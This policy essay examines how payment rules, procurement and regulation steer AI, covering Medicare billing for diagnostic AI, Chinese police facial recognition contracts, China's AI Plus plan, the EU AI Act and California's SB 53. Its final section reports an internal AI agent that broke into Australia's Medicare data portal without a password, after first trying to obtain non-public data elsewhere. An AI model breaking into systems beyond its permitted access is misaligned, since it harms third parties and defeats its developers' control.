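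When the British government wanted AI for broad social aims, it chose a competition rather than an advance market commitment. Its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, announced in August 2026, invited start-ups to work on problems such as hospital waiting lists and national security. In a competition, officials can compare actual proposals and do not have to describe the right product in advance. But they have to pick the winners themselves, which an advance market commitment is supposed to make unnecessary. Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, reports the first two awards under the government's scheme for buying from such companies.

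A promise could still work for a narrower task that people already agree on. A health service could commit to buying software that finds a particular cancer on scans at a treatable stage, with a stated accuracy on images that the developer has never seen, from hospitals that the developer did not choose. Hospitals could pay part of the price, so that they would refuse software that passed the test but was useless on the ward. But this safeguard depends on how hospitals are paid. A hospital paid for each admission might refuse software that keeps patients healthy at home and contribute to software that finds more patients to treat.

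## Medicare payment and the market for medical AI

A company that wants to sell medical AI in the United States usually depends on decisions by two federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the product can be sold. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare insurance programme, decides whether doctors and hospitals can charge Medicare for using it. Private insurers set their own terms but often follow Medicare. The government mostly doesn't buy the software, and many firms develop it independently, but these decisions affect which products are worth making.

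### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. People often notice nothing until their sight is at risk, so medical societies recommend an eye examination every year. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* estimates that systematic screening prevents 95 percent of vision loss. But specialists are scarce, patients miss appointments, and some doctors never refer them.

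IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary doctor's office do the test. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software immediately reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist. It is autonomous, meaning that no doctor has to interpret the photographs first.

The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and his colleagues tested the software at primary care clinics on 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease. Clinic staff operated the system after standard training. Certified photographers also took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, which experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The researchers set two main accuracy targets in advance: sensitivity, the share of patients with more than mild disease whom the software detected, above 85 percent, and specificity, the share of other patients whom it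 correctly cleared, above 82.5 percent. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the software achieved a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent, and could use the pictures from 96.1 percent of patients.

About 24 percent of the participants had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 similar patients with usable pictures, the software would refer about 279 to a specialist, of whom 208 would have the disease. It would miss about 30 others with the disease. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be slightly below the target. The trial measured only whether the software detected disease, and patients benefit from the result only if treatment follows.

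The FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, in April 2018. It used its De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. But doctors had no billing code that described the service until January 2021, and Medicare did not set a national price until 2022.

That price was about $45 for each use in a doctor's office. Suppose a camera costs $15,000 and a practice keeps $20 of each payment after paying its staff and the software company. The practice would have to test 750 patients to recover the camera's cost. A practice that tests 150 diabetic patients a year would need five years, while a large clinic could recover the cost in months.

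A low fee therefore gives the manufacturer a reason to make the equipment cheaper. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the company's 2023 test, at eight primary care sites, of a version with a less expensive handheld camera. The new camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two.

### Many authorised products, few paid uses

In September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. Far fewer products have their own billing codes. In March 2026 Serif Health, a company that analyses medical prices, selected 21 groups of AI procedures with 48 codes in total.

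These two totals exaggerate the gap because several products can share a code, and many others are features of a scanner or help a radiologist whose fee insurers already pay. Insurance claims give a more direct measure of paid use. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes specific to AI. Only software for coronary artery disease and diabetic retinopathy had more than 10,000 claims. Use was more common in richer areas, in cities and around academic hospitals.

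*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later found the same concentration among privately insured adults, using claims for almost 16 million people. Between 2018 and 2023, doctors used separately billed AI software 14,133 times on 8,272 of them, or about one person in 1,900. Annual use grew from 335 uses to 6,939. Three quarters of all uses were of one service, which estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Medicare pays hospitals roughly $1,000 for it, more than twenty times the fee for the eye test. The price probably helps explain its lead, although it also had a billing code three years before the eye test did.

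All the other services combined were used 3,558 times. If only one in twenty people in the study had diabetes, about 800,000 needed a yearly eye exam, so the software can have reached only a tiny fraction of them. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed it, but that figure doesn't measure how often they use it.

Claims data also show no use of a service before it has a billing code. Some of the apparent growth after 2021 may therefore be use that was already occurring but not recorded, and neither study can isolate how much the code itself contributed.

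### Three ways to pay

Medicare pays a fee for each use of the eye test and the heart scan. This rewards products that perform a distinct task many times, whether or not patients get better. It works well for a test that every diabetic patient should have once a year, but badly for software that makes a visit unnecessary, because the clinic loses the fee for the visit.

Medicare normally pays a hospital a fixed amount for an inpatient stay, based mainly on the diagnosis, so the hospital bears the cost of any new device. For two or three years, Medicare can make an add-on payment of 65 percent of either the device's cost or the amount by which the stay's cost exceeds the normal payment, whichever is less. If a hospital receives $20,000 for a stay that costs $22,000, including a $3,000 device, the add-on is $1,300. In 2020 Medicare approved up to $1,040 per patient for Viz.ai's software, which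 examines brain scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist. The add-on favours expensive new products for hospital inpatients and would not apply to a $45 test in a family doctor's office.

When Medicare pays for outcomes, some of the money depends on the patient's health. Medicare is testing this in a voluntary programme called ACCESS, which pays organisations a recurring amount to manage chronic conditions with the help of technology. The American Medical Association's *New voluntary CMS pay model encourages use of health tech* gives the example of an outcome in which a patient's blood pressure falls by 10 millimetres of mercury. A company that achieves this with automated coaching instead of frequent appointments keeps the savings. CMS (2025) says such payments "channel innovation toward value rather than volume".

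| Form of payment | What earns the money | Products it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per use | Each test or analysis | Tests that a clinic repeats on many patients, and high-priced scans |
| Temporary add-on | Use of a costly new product during a hospital stay | New hospital technology that needs a few years to become established |
| Outcome | A measured improvement in health | Software that manages chronic illness with fewer staff or visits |

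Outcome payments favour results that appear quickly. A company can show a fall in blood pressure within a year, but the blindness that an eye test prevents might not have occurred for another decade. A programme could pay for each completed eye test instead, but it would then be paying for an activity rather than an outcome.

### What Medicare changed in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 CMS asked the public how it should pay for medical software. Its fees for outpatient care mostly reflect staff time, equipment and supplies, which are poor measures of what an algorithm is worth. Subscriptions make the problem worse because the cost of each analysis depends on how many the hospital runs. With a $50,000 annual subscription, each analysis costs $500 if the hospital runs 100 a year and $5 if it runs 10,000.

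CMS proposed an interim answer in July 2026. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) describes a new category, "Software as a Medical Service", for software that produces medical information, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. The category excludes billing software and ordinary hospital IT. CMS listed 36 codes, including automated analysis of retinal images, and proposed to move 21 of them into payment groups for new technology at close to their existing prices. Bettelheim's *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (2026) reports that Medicare recognised the category in a payment rule in November, but that officials are still working out what some of the services are worth.

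CMS also made temporary add-on payments harder to get. Since 2020, products with the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which the agency gives to promising devices for serious conditions, had been exempt from proving that they were substantially better than existing treatments. The hospital payment rule for fiscal 2027 repealed this exemption, so every applicant must show substantial clinical improvement beginning with applications for fiscal 2028, according to Becker's Spine Review's *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments*. This should give firms a stronger reason to study whether patients benefit, although a large company can afford such a study more easily than a start-up.

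In November 2026 CMS presented its new payment rule for doctors as a shift away from "sick care". The agency also issued a roadmap that proposes outcome-based payments for AI in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. Bettelheim reports that the administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care and to test other payment methods with the states. These plans could change what companies develop, but it is too early for evidence that they have.

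### Does payment bring useful products into clinics?

Device makers argue that doctors cannot offer a useful product if they lose money each time they use it. In *Final CMS Hospital Outpatient Payment Rule Contains Significant Improvement for Patient Access*, their trade association, AdvaMed, called for a formal way to pay for FDA-authorised AI. The eye test supports their case because it can reach patients who would otherwise go without. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues in which every young person with diabetes offered autonomous AI completed the examination, compared with 22 percent of the comparison group, who had to visit an eye specialist.

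Critics reply that the usual payment methods favour the wrong inventions. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that most payments depend on clinicians' time and activities, which discourages investment in tools that would reduce visits and procedures. A fee for each analysis also gives a clinic a reason to run software on patients who don't need it. Bettelheim points out that if AI reduces the work a service requires, Medicare may keep paying a rate based on the old amount of labour.

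Hospitals can avoid these difficulties by buying administrative software. Bettelheim cites the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, which found that health systems favour such software because its financial benefits are more reliable. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) explains that software that manages a hospital's bills also needs no FDA authorisation. A start-up choosing between billing software and software that spots patients at risk of a stroke can therefore sell the billing software without a clinical trial or a payment code.

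Powell and Jung report a similar imbalance in their think tank's analysis of AI firms. Far more of the health care firms work on clinical applications than on prevention. They also find a mismatch between what innovators work on, mainly diagnosis and treatment, and what health workers need, such as better care in the community.

But the critics' evidence comes from a study of AI innovation in Britain, so Medicare's fees cannot be the main cause of firms' preference for diagnosis. Firms everywhere may prefer it because hospitals hold large collections of medical images for training software. In the United States, too, authorised devices are concentrated in specialties that rely on images, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The categories can also mislead, since the retinal software makes a diagnosis but its purpose is to prevent blindness,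 and Medicare pays for it per use. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for products that replace paid work and weaker for screening tests, where the problem may be that the fee is too low for small clinics.

Paying for outcomes would create other ways to earn money without helping anyone. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so if a company enrols people just after an unusually high reading, many will have a lower reading next time even without treatment. The company could also seek out motivated patients and avoid those with unstable housing or several illnesses. Medicare can adjust its payments only for the differences it can measure.

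### What the FDA's review contributed

Medicare pays the same fee for an eye test whether the software is right or wrong. A patient whom it wrongly clears may feel well for years, and nothing on the insurance claim would reveal the mistake. Even if Medicare paid based on outcomes, the error would come to light too late to protect that patient. The FDA required evidence of accuracy before the product went on sale. The trial supplied it by testing the software in the kind of clinic that would use it and comparing its results with those of independent experts. That evidence was especially important because no doctor would check each result.

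Most devices face a less demanding test. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 percent of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's list had used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* cites research showing that most authorised medical AI devices had undergone only retrospective studies, which use existing records.

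The 510(k) route also affects the direction of innovation, as the approval rules for GM crops did. Developing a variation on an authorised device is usually cheaper than seeking approval for a new type. The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR gave later makers of retinal software a product to compare theirs with, and the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020.

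## Chinese police purchases of facial recognition

In the 2010s, Chinese police forces bought facial recognition systems from a young industry with thousands of firms. The records cover so many contracts that economists could later compare the firms statistically and measure what they built next. By contrast, the evidence that government orders changed microchips and airbags comes mainly from the sequence of events.

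### What the police bought

Facial recognition software checks whether a picture of a face matches other pictures. Its developers need enormous numbers of faces to train it, preferably with the same people filmed from several angles. China's public security bureaus, which run the police, were collecting this kind of video from street cameras, and they hired private firms to process it. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in the northern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

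A firm that built such a system worked with the city's video, and sometimes with pictures labelled with people's names. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, explain how access to this data could help the firm sell to private customers. The firm could train its software on police video, then adapt it for a shop that wanted to track customers and predict what they would buy. The founder of a leading Chinese AI firm said in 2019 that government data were "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us".

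But police work could also hold back a firm's commercial products, because an engineer working on a police contract cannot write software for shops at the same time. In the economists' model, a firm can use the same data and trained software for both kinds of customer, but an hour of an engineer's time for only one. Either effect can be larger in the model, so the economists had to measure the result.

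### How the study measured the effect

Researchers identified 7,837 Chinese firms that worked on facial recognition and found 28,023 police contracts with them in a finance ministry database of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

The study tracked what the firms built through a government register in which Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. As a check, it compared the register with the share prospectus of Megvii, a large facial recognition company. The register included all 103 products listed in the prospectus.

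They then separated government products from commercial ones. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest by their descriptions. A "visual recognition system for smart retail" counted as commercial, and a system for monitoring main roads counted as government software. Products with no clear customer went into a third group. The network identified the right customer only about 72 percent of the time, so the split is approximate, but the results held when they kept only the commercial products classified with the most confidence.

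The study had no data on how much video each firm received, so it used the number of high-resolution cameras per person that local governments had already bought in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province. A dense network films the same people repeatedly, which makes better training material. The study classed a police contract as data-rich if its prefecture had more cameras per person than the median at the time, and data-scarce if it had fewer.

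Finally, they compared each firm's output before and after its first police contract. Let *S* be the average rise in a firm's registered products after a data-scarce contract, and *R* the average rise after a data-rich one, both adjusted for trends that affected all the firms. The effect of the additional data is then *R* − *S*. The table gives the results three years after the contract.

| Kind of software | Rise after a data-scarce contract (*S*) | Rise after a data-rich contract (*R*) | Difference (*R* − *S*) |
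| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial | 5.8 products | 7.7 products | 1.9 products |
| Government | 5.6 products | 8.5 products | 2.9 products |

Before their first police contract, these firms had registered an average of 9.4 commercial products and 7.8 government products. The additional data raised commercial output by about a fifth of the earlier commercial average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The increase is therefore fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. The estimated effect on government software is larger, so the data may also have shifted firms towards government work, but the two margins of error overlap.

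### Whether the data made the difference

Simply comparing firms with and without police contracts would be misleading, because the police probably chose strong firms, and any government contract brings money, contacts and a better reputation. Comparing two groups of police suppliers removes much of this problem, since both had these advantages.

Even so, firms with data-rich contracts were older, had more capital (about $35 million on average, against $20 million for the other firms) and had already produced more software. Comparing each firm with its own past adjusts for differences that stay the same over time. The two groups' output had also followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it less likely that police in heavily filmed areas simply picked firms whose output was already growing faster.

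The study then tested other explanations. Data-rich contracts might have been worth more money, come from richer places or involved different tasks, but adjusting for all three barely changed the result. To test whether political connections explained the effect, the study excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and then contracts from each firm's home province. To test the role of reputation, it looked only at firms whose parent company already had a government contract, since another contract should have added little to the company's reputation. The effect remained in each case.

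The measure of data is the weakest point, because a prefecture with many cameras may also have had more demanding police, whose complaints taught the firm how to improve its product. The paper compares the wording of the contracts, but this can detect only the demands that officials wrote down. More firms bid for data-rich contracts, and they bid lower prices, which suggests that they valued the data. But the extra bids also gave the police more firms to choose from, and the police may have recognised promise that a firm's earlier output didn't reveal. The register also counts a minor program and a bestseller equally.

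On balance, the study gives good evidence that contracts in heavily filmed places led firms to build more, and reasonable evidence that the data was a main cause.

### Unrest, purchases and exports

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the same contracts to study whether Chinese authorities bought facial recognition to control unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

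Something else, such as rapid economic change, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The paper therefore predicts unrest from local weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Weather affects whether people gather in the streets but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. The estimated effect of this predicted unrest on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The police also bought more cameras after unrest. Departments that bought the software later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

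The effect of the purchases on later unrest is harder to measure, because the police bought most where they expected trouble. The study compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually increases unrest. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather increased unrest by about a quarter less. Where they had also accumulated more cameras, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which is evidence against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

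This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. Although the weather was effectively random, the amount of software each police force already owned was not. The simplest version of the estimate also passes only a lenient statistical test. The measure of unrest depends on news reports, so some of the apparent fall could reflect less reporting, although results were similar for types of unrest that differed in political sensitivity.

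Firms that won their first police contract after a quarter of above-median unrest registered about ten more products over the next two years, about five of them commercial. The gap was similar in a comparison with firms that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. But it fell to about four products, with a margin of error that included zero, after adjustment for the firm's size and the contract's value. The paper argues that this adjustment removes part of the effect being measured, since money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. With unrest predicted from the weather, the adjusted gap was again about four products, but statistically clearer.

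Police suppliers were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms with other public contracts. This is a large increase from a very low base, since the data include only 176 export deals among all 7,837 firms. Many of these records come from a bibliography of governments buying AI for surveillance, so the exports partly spread the same use of the technology to other countries.

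### A large customer with data to offer

Facial recognition had far more independent firms than the early microchip industry, and only 14 percent of them won a government contract in these records. Neither study reports the state's share of the industry's sales. The firms as a whole registered more commercial products than government ones, so the Chinese state was clearly not their only important customer, whereas the American government had been the only important customer for chips in 1962. Yet the Chinese state's purchases changed what firms made, because it was a large customer and its police contracts gave firms, beyond payment, something scarce that private customers could not easily match.

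Other public bodies also hold scarce data, such as the health records and satellite images that Beraja and colleagues mention. A health service that wanted better screening tests could let its suppliers train software on its scans, which might attract firms that would otherwise ignore a small order. But patients may object, and a contract that forbids suppliers to train on patient records protects their privacy but removes this incentive. Beraja and colleagues also warn that giving data to selected firms can discourage others from entering the market. *AI-tocracy* found no sign that firms without contracts produced less software, though it covered only two years after each purchase.

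The purchases steered the technology toward what Chinese police wanted, which was to identify and track people, including people who might protest. The people in the videos had no say in the contract. Spillover to the private market also meant that shops could track their customers, so it was less clearly a benefit than in the history of microchips. In an earlier version of their study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) concluded from an economic model that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth but also distort innovation and infringe on civil liberties. Suppliers sometimes resist such uses, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

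The studies show that facial recognition firms produced more, but not how far the purchases redirected AI as a whole. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether the increase reduced work on other kinds of AI. If the police contracts drew engineers away from medical imaging, for instance, the loss would not appear in records of facial recognition firms.

The industry later lost foreign business because of its work for the police. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several of the industry's leading firms, including Hikvision, Megvii and Yitu, over their role in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

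### The AI Plus plan

China's government has since tried to spread AI through the whole economy. In August 2025 the State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the AI Plus plan. The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, governance and international cooperation. It sets targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

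These percentages apply to the country as a whole, and the plan neither divides them by sector nor defines penetration. Separate plans set goals for particular industries, mostly as numbers of firms or projects:

- **Manufacturing.** The government wants to select 1,000 model companies, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. It also wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.
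- **Software.** By 2028 more than 20,000 large software companies should be using AI development platforms, and the industry should have produced 100 leading applications of AI agents, ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) reports.

An adoption target mainly aims to speed up the use of AI. A factory that uses AI to prevent accidents and one that uses it to monitor workers' toilet breaks would both count towards it. But parts of the AI Plus plan also try to influence how AI is developed and used. The State Council wants to guide innovation towards areas that could create many jobs, and to use AI agents in dangerous work and where workers are scarce. It also wants more AI in "public security early warning", so the earlier use of AI for public security continues alongside the new uses.

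The plan mentions government procurement only briefly, as one of several policies that officials should use fully. It gives more detail on data, which the state is to support by building high-quality datasets for particular applications, releasing copyrighted material from publicly funded projects and experimenting with ways to pay data suppliers. If officials carry this out, firms could obtain some public data without winning a police contract.

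### Evidence of its effects by late 2026

Official figures suggest rapid progress. *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites the national planning agency's figure that AI penetration in key industries has passed 80 percent. The article does not list the industries or explain whether a company counts if it uses AI for a single task. The figure therefore can't show whether China has met its 70 percent target, which concerns devices and agents. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that the planning agency also counts more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, where AI inspects products and diagnoses faults.

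Surveys showing when people in China started using generative AI make the plan's influence look smaller. China Innovation Watch reports that 602 million people, or 42.8 percent of the population, had used it by December 2025, up 353 million in a year. But ThePrint reports that the number had already reached 515 million in June, two months before the government published the plan. About three quarters of the year's growth therefore came in the first half. Growth may have slowed after June for other reasons, but the plan cannot have caused most of the year's increase.

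Widespread use of AI is also weak evidence that firms benefit from it. An Accenture survey from before the plan found that only 21 percent of 163 Chinese firms could extend AI beyond pilot projects, according to Yicai Global's *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*. More recently, the head of data and AI at Accenture China said that companies were adding tens of millions of yuan to their annual budgets after adopting AI, without visible returns. In Yicai Global's *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*, he blames firms that have not decided which problem AI should solve or how to measure the result. A national adoption target could make this worse, because a company can help to meet it without making either decision.

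Yang Chao, a researcher at a state think tank, told China Daily that the main obstacles to using AI in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production processes, and cost, rather than the limits of the models. The government is responding with a network of pilot bases, where companies can test AI on real industrial problems and share computing power, models and data. Xinhua counts more than 30, including one in the eastern city of Jinan that is to build 20 demonstration projects for industrial software. If the bases give firms factory data they could not otherwise get, they may influence what firms develop much as the police contracts did, but for a different purpose. Testing this would require comparing firms that received the data with similar firms that did not, as economists did for facial recognition.

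## Risk rules for developers of general-purpose AI in Europe and California

China's AI Plus plan lists the fields in which the government wants people to use more AI. The EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) instead regulate the firms that make general-purpose models. Both laws mostly require these firms to look for dangers, reduce them and report what goes wrong.

### What Europe requires of model makers

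Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has four basic duties, wherever it is based. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

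The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold because of its abilities, as Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* explains. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite reaching it.

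Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks they find, record and report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them from intruders.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, but its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and checks each model against that limit before release. It must consider at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The deadline for a first report on an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen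 days for some other harms.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

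The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not suspend the duties on makers of general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. It did postpone the rules for high-risk uses, the part of the Act that deals most directly with particular applications of AI. The rules for listed fields such as hiring and education moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

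Mondaq reports that the amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain applications built on general-purpose models, as well as AI within very large online platforms and search engines.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

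SB 53 deals with a narrower set of dangers than the European Act. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
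- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, and must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover models that the developer uses internally but has not released, and the developer must send the state a summary of the risks from that use, normally every three months.

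Each large company writes its own framework, and the law does not specify how safe a model must be. A company may weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises more therefore takes on stricter legal obligations. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for any company above the revenue threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

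New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The federal government has opposed state rules of this kind, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but Congress had not overridden them by early December 2026. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, found no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August. Two drafts would have replaced much of the state legislation:

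- In June, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.

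After the Democrats won the November midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard had become possible.

### What the duties say about uses

The table sets out the main duties and how each one bears on which uses firms develop.

| Subject | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Bearing on uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
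| Information | Documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model | Public report on each frontier model, including its intended uses | Tells others what the developer has chosen |
| Training data | Copyright policy and public summary of the data | None | Affects what the model learns from |
| Testing and risk reduction | Compulsory evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | A framework that each large developer writes and follows | Discourages abilities that help attackers |
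| Security | Protection of the model and its hardware | Framework must cover theft of unreleased models | None |
| Incidents | Report to the AI Office | Report to the state | None |

California's requirement that developers state a model's intended uses comes closest to addressing its purpose. But a developer can state that its model is a general assistant, and nobody has the power to demand a different answer. Europe's requirement that developers provide information to firms building on their models makes applications easier to develop, but it helps makers of billing software as much as makers of software for stroke care.

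One part of SB 53 does concern the direction of AI development. It sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers an alternative to renting from large cloud companies. But this is public investment and places no duty on developers.

The European Act's other chapters deal more with how AI is used. The Act originally banned eight practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. European start-ups therefore have much less reason to develop some of the surveillance systems that Chinese police bought. The Omnibus added two bans, in effect since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

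For high-risk uses, the Act requires makers of AI systems to manage risks, check their data and provide for human oversight. These rules raise costs across a whole field without distinguishing between better and worse products. In hiring, for example, the same duties apply to a program that favours applicants who resemble the current staff and to one that finds good candidates whom recruiters overlook. The rules may make hiring software in Europe safer, but they give firms no reason to choose the second program. They may even push investment towards fields with fewer rules, such as advertising, just as approval costs can discourage work on minor crops.

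So the complaint from the dispute over GM crops, that risk regulation leaves a technology's purpose to its makers, largely applies to both laws. The criticism that regulation comes too late applies less. A European developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, and California's framework must cover internal use before release. But starting earlier only gives regulators more time to look for dangers, without giving them a say in the technology's purpose.

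### Why regulate the developer at all

Very few companies make the leading models. The House draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Medicine alone has far more application makers. If a developer removes a dangerous ability from a model before release, the change reaches every application built on that model, including those whose makers would never have thought to request it.

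Some harm also falls on people who have no contract with anyone in the supply chain. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in the Australian parliament. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Then it found a way to make the Medicare server run its commands without a password, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

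OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It notified the government on 10 September, 83 days after the event, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email, so the government caused some of the delay too.

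No purchasing condition could have prevented this. Even if the Australian government had been an OpenAI customer, excellent contract terms would have applied only to the products it bought, and OpenAI was not selling this agent to anyone. The agency could have protected itself by securing its portal, but it depended on OpenAI to restrain the agent and to tell it what the agent was.

Yet the existing upstream rules might not have helped either. The breach did not cause death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, any of which would have made it a critical safety incident under SB 53. It could otherwise qualify only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised a catastrophic risk. The law's 15-day reporting deadline, which OpenAI would have missed by two weeks, therefore probably did not apply. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report to California rather than to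 Australia. The European duties cover models on the EU market, and it is unclear whether they would extend to an internal agent that broke into an Australian server.

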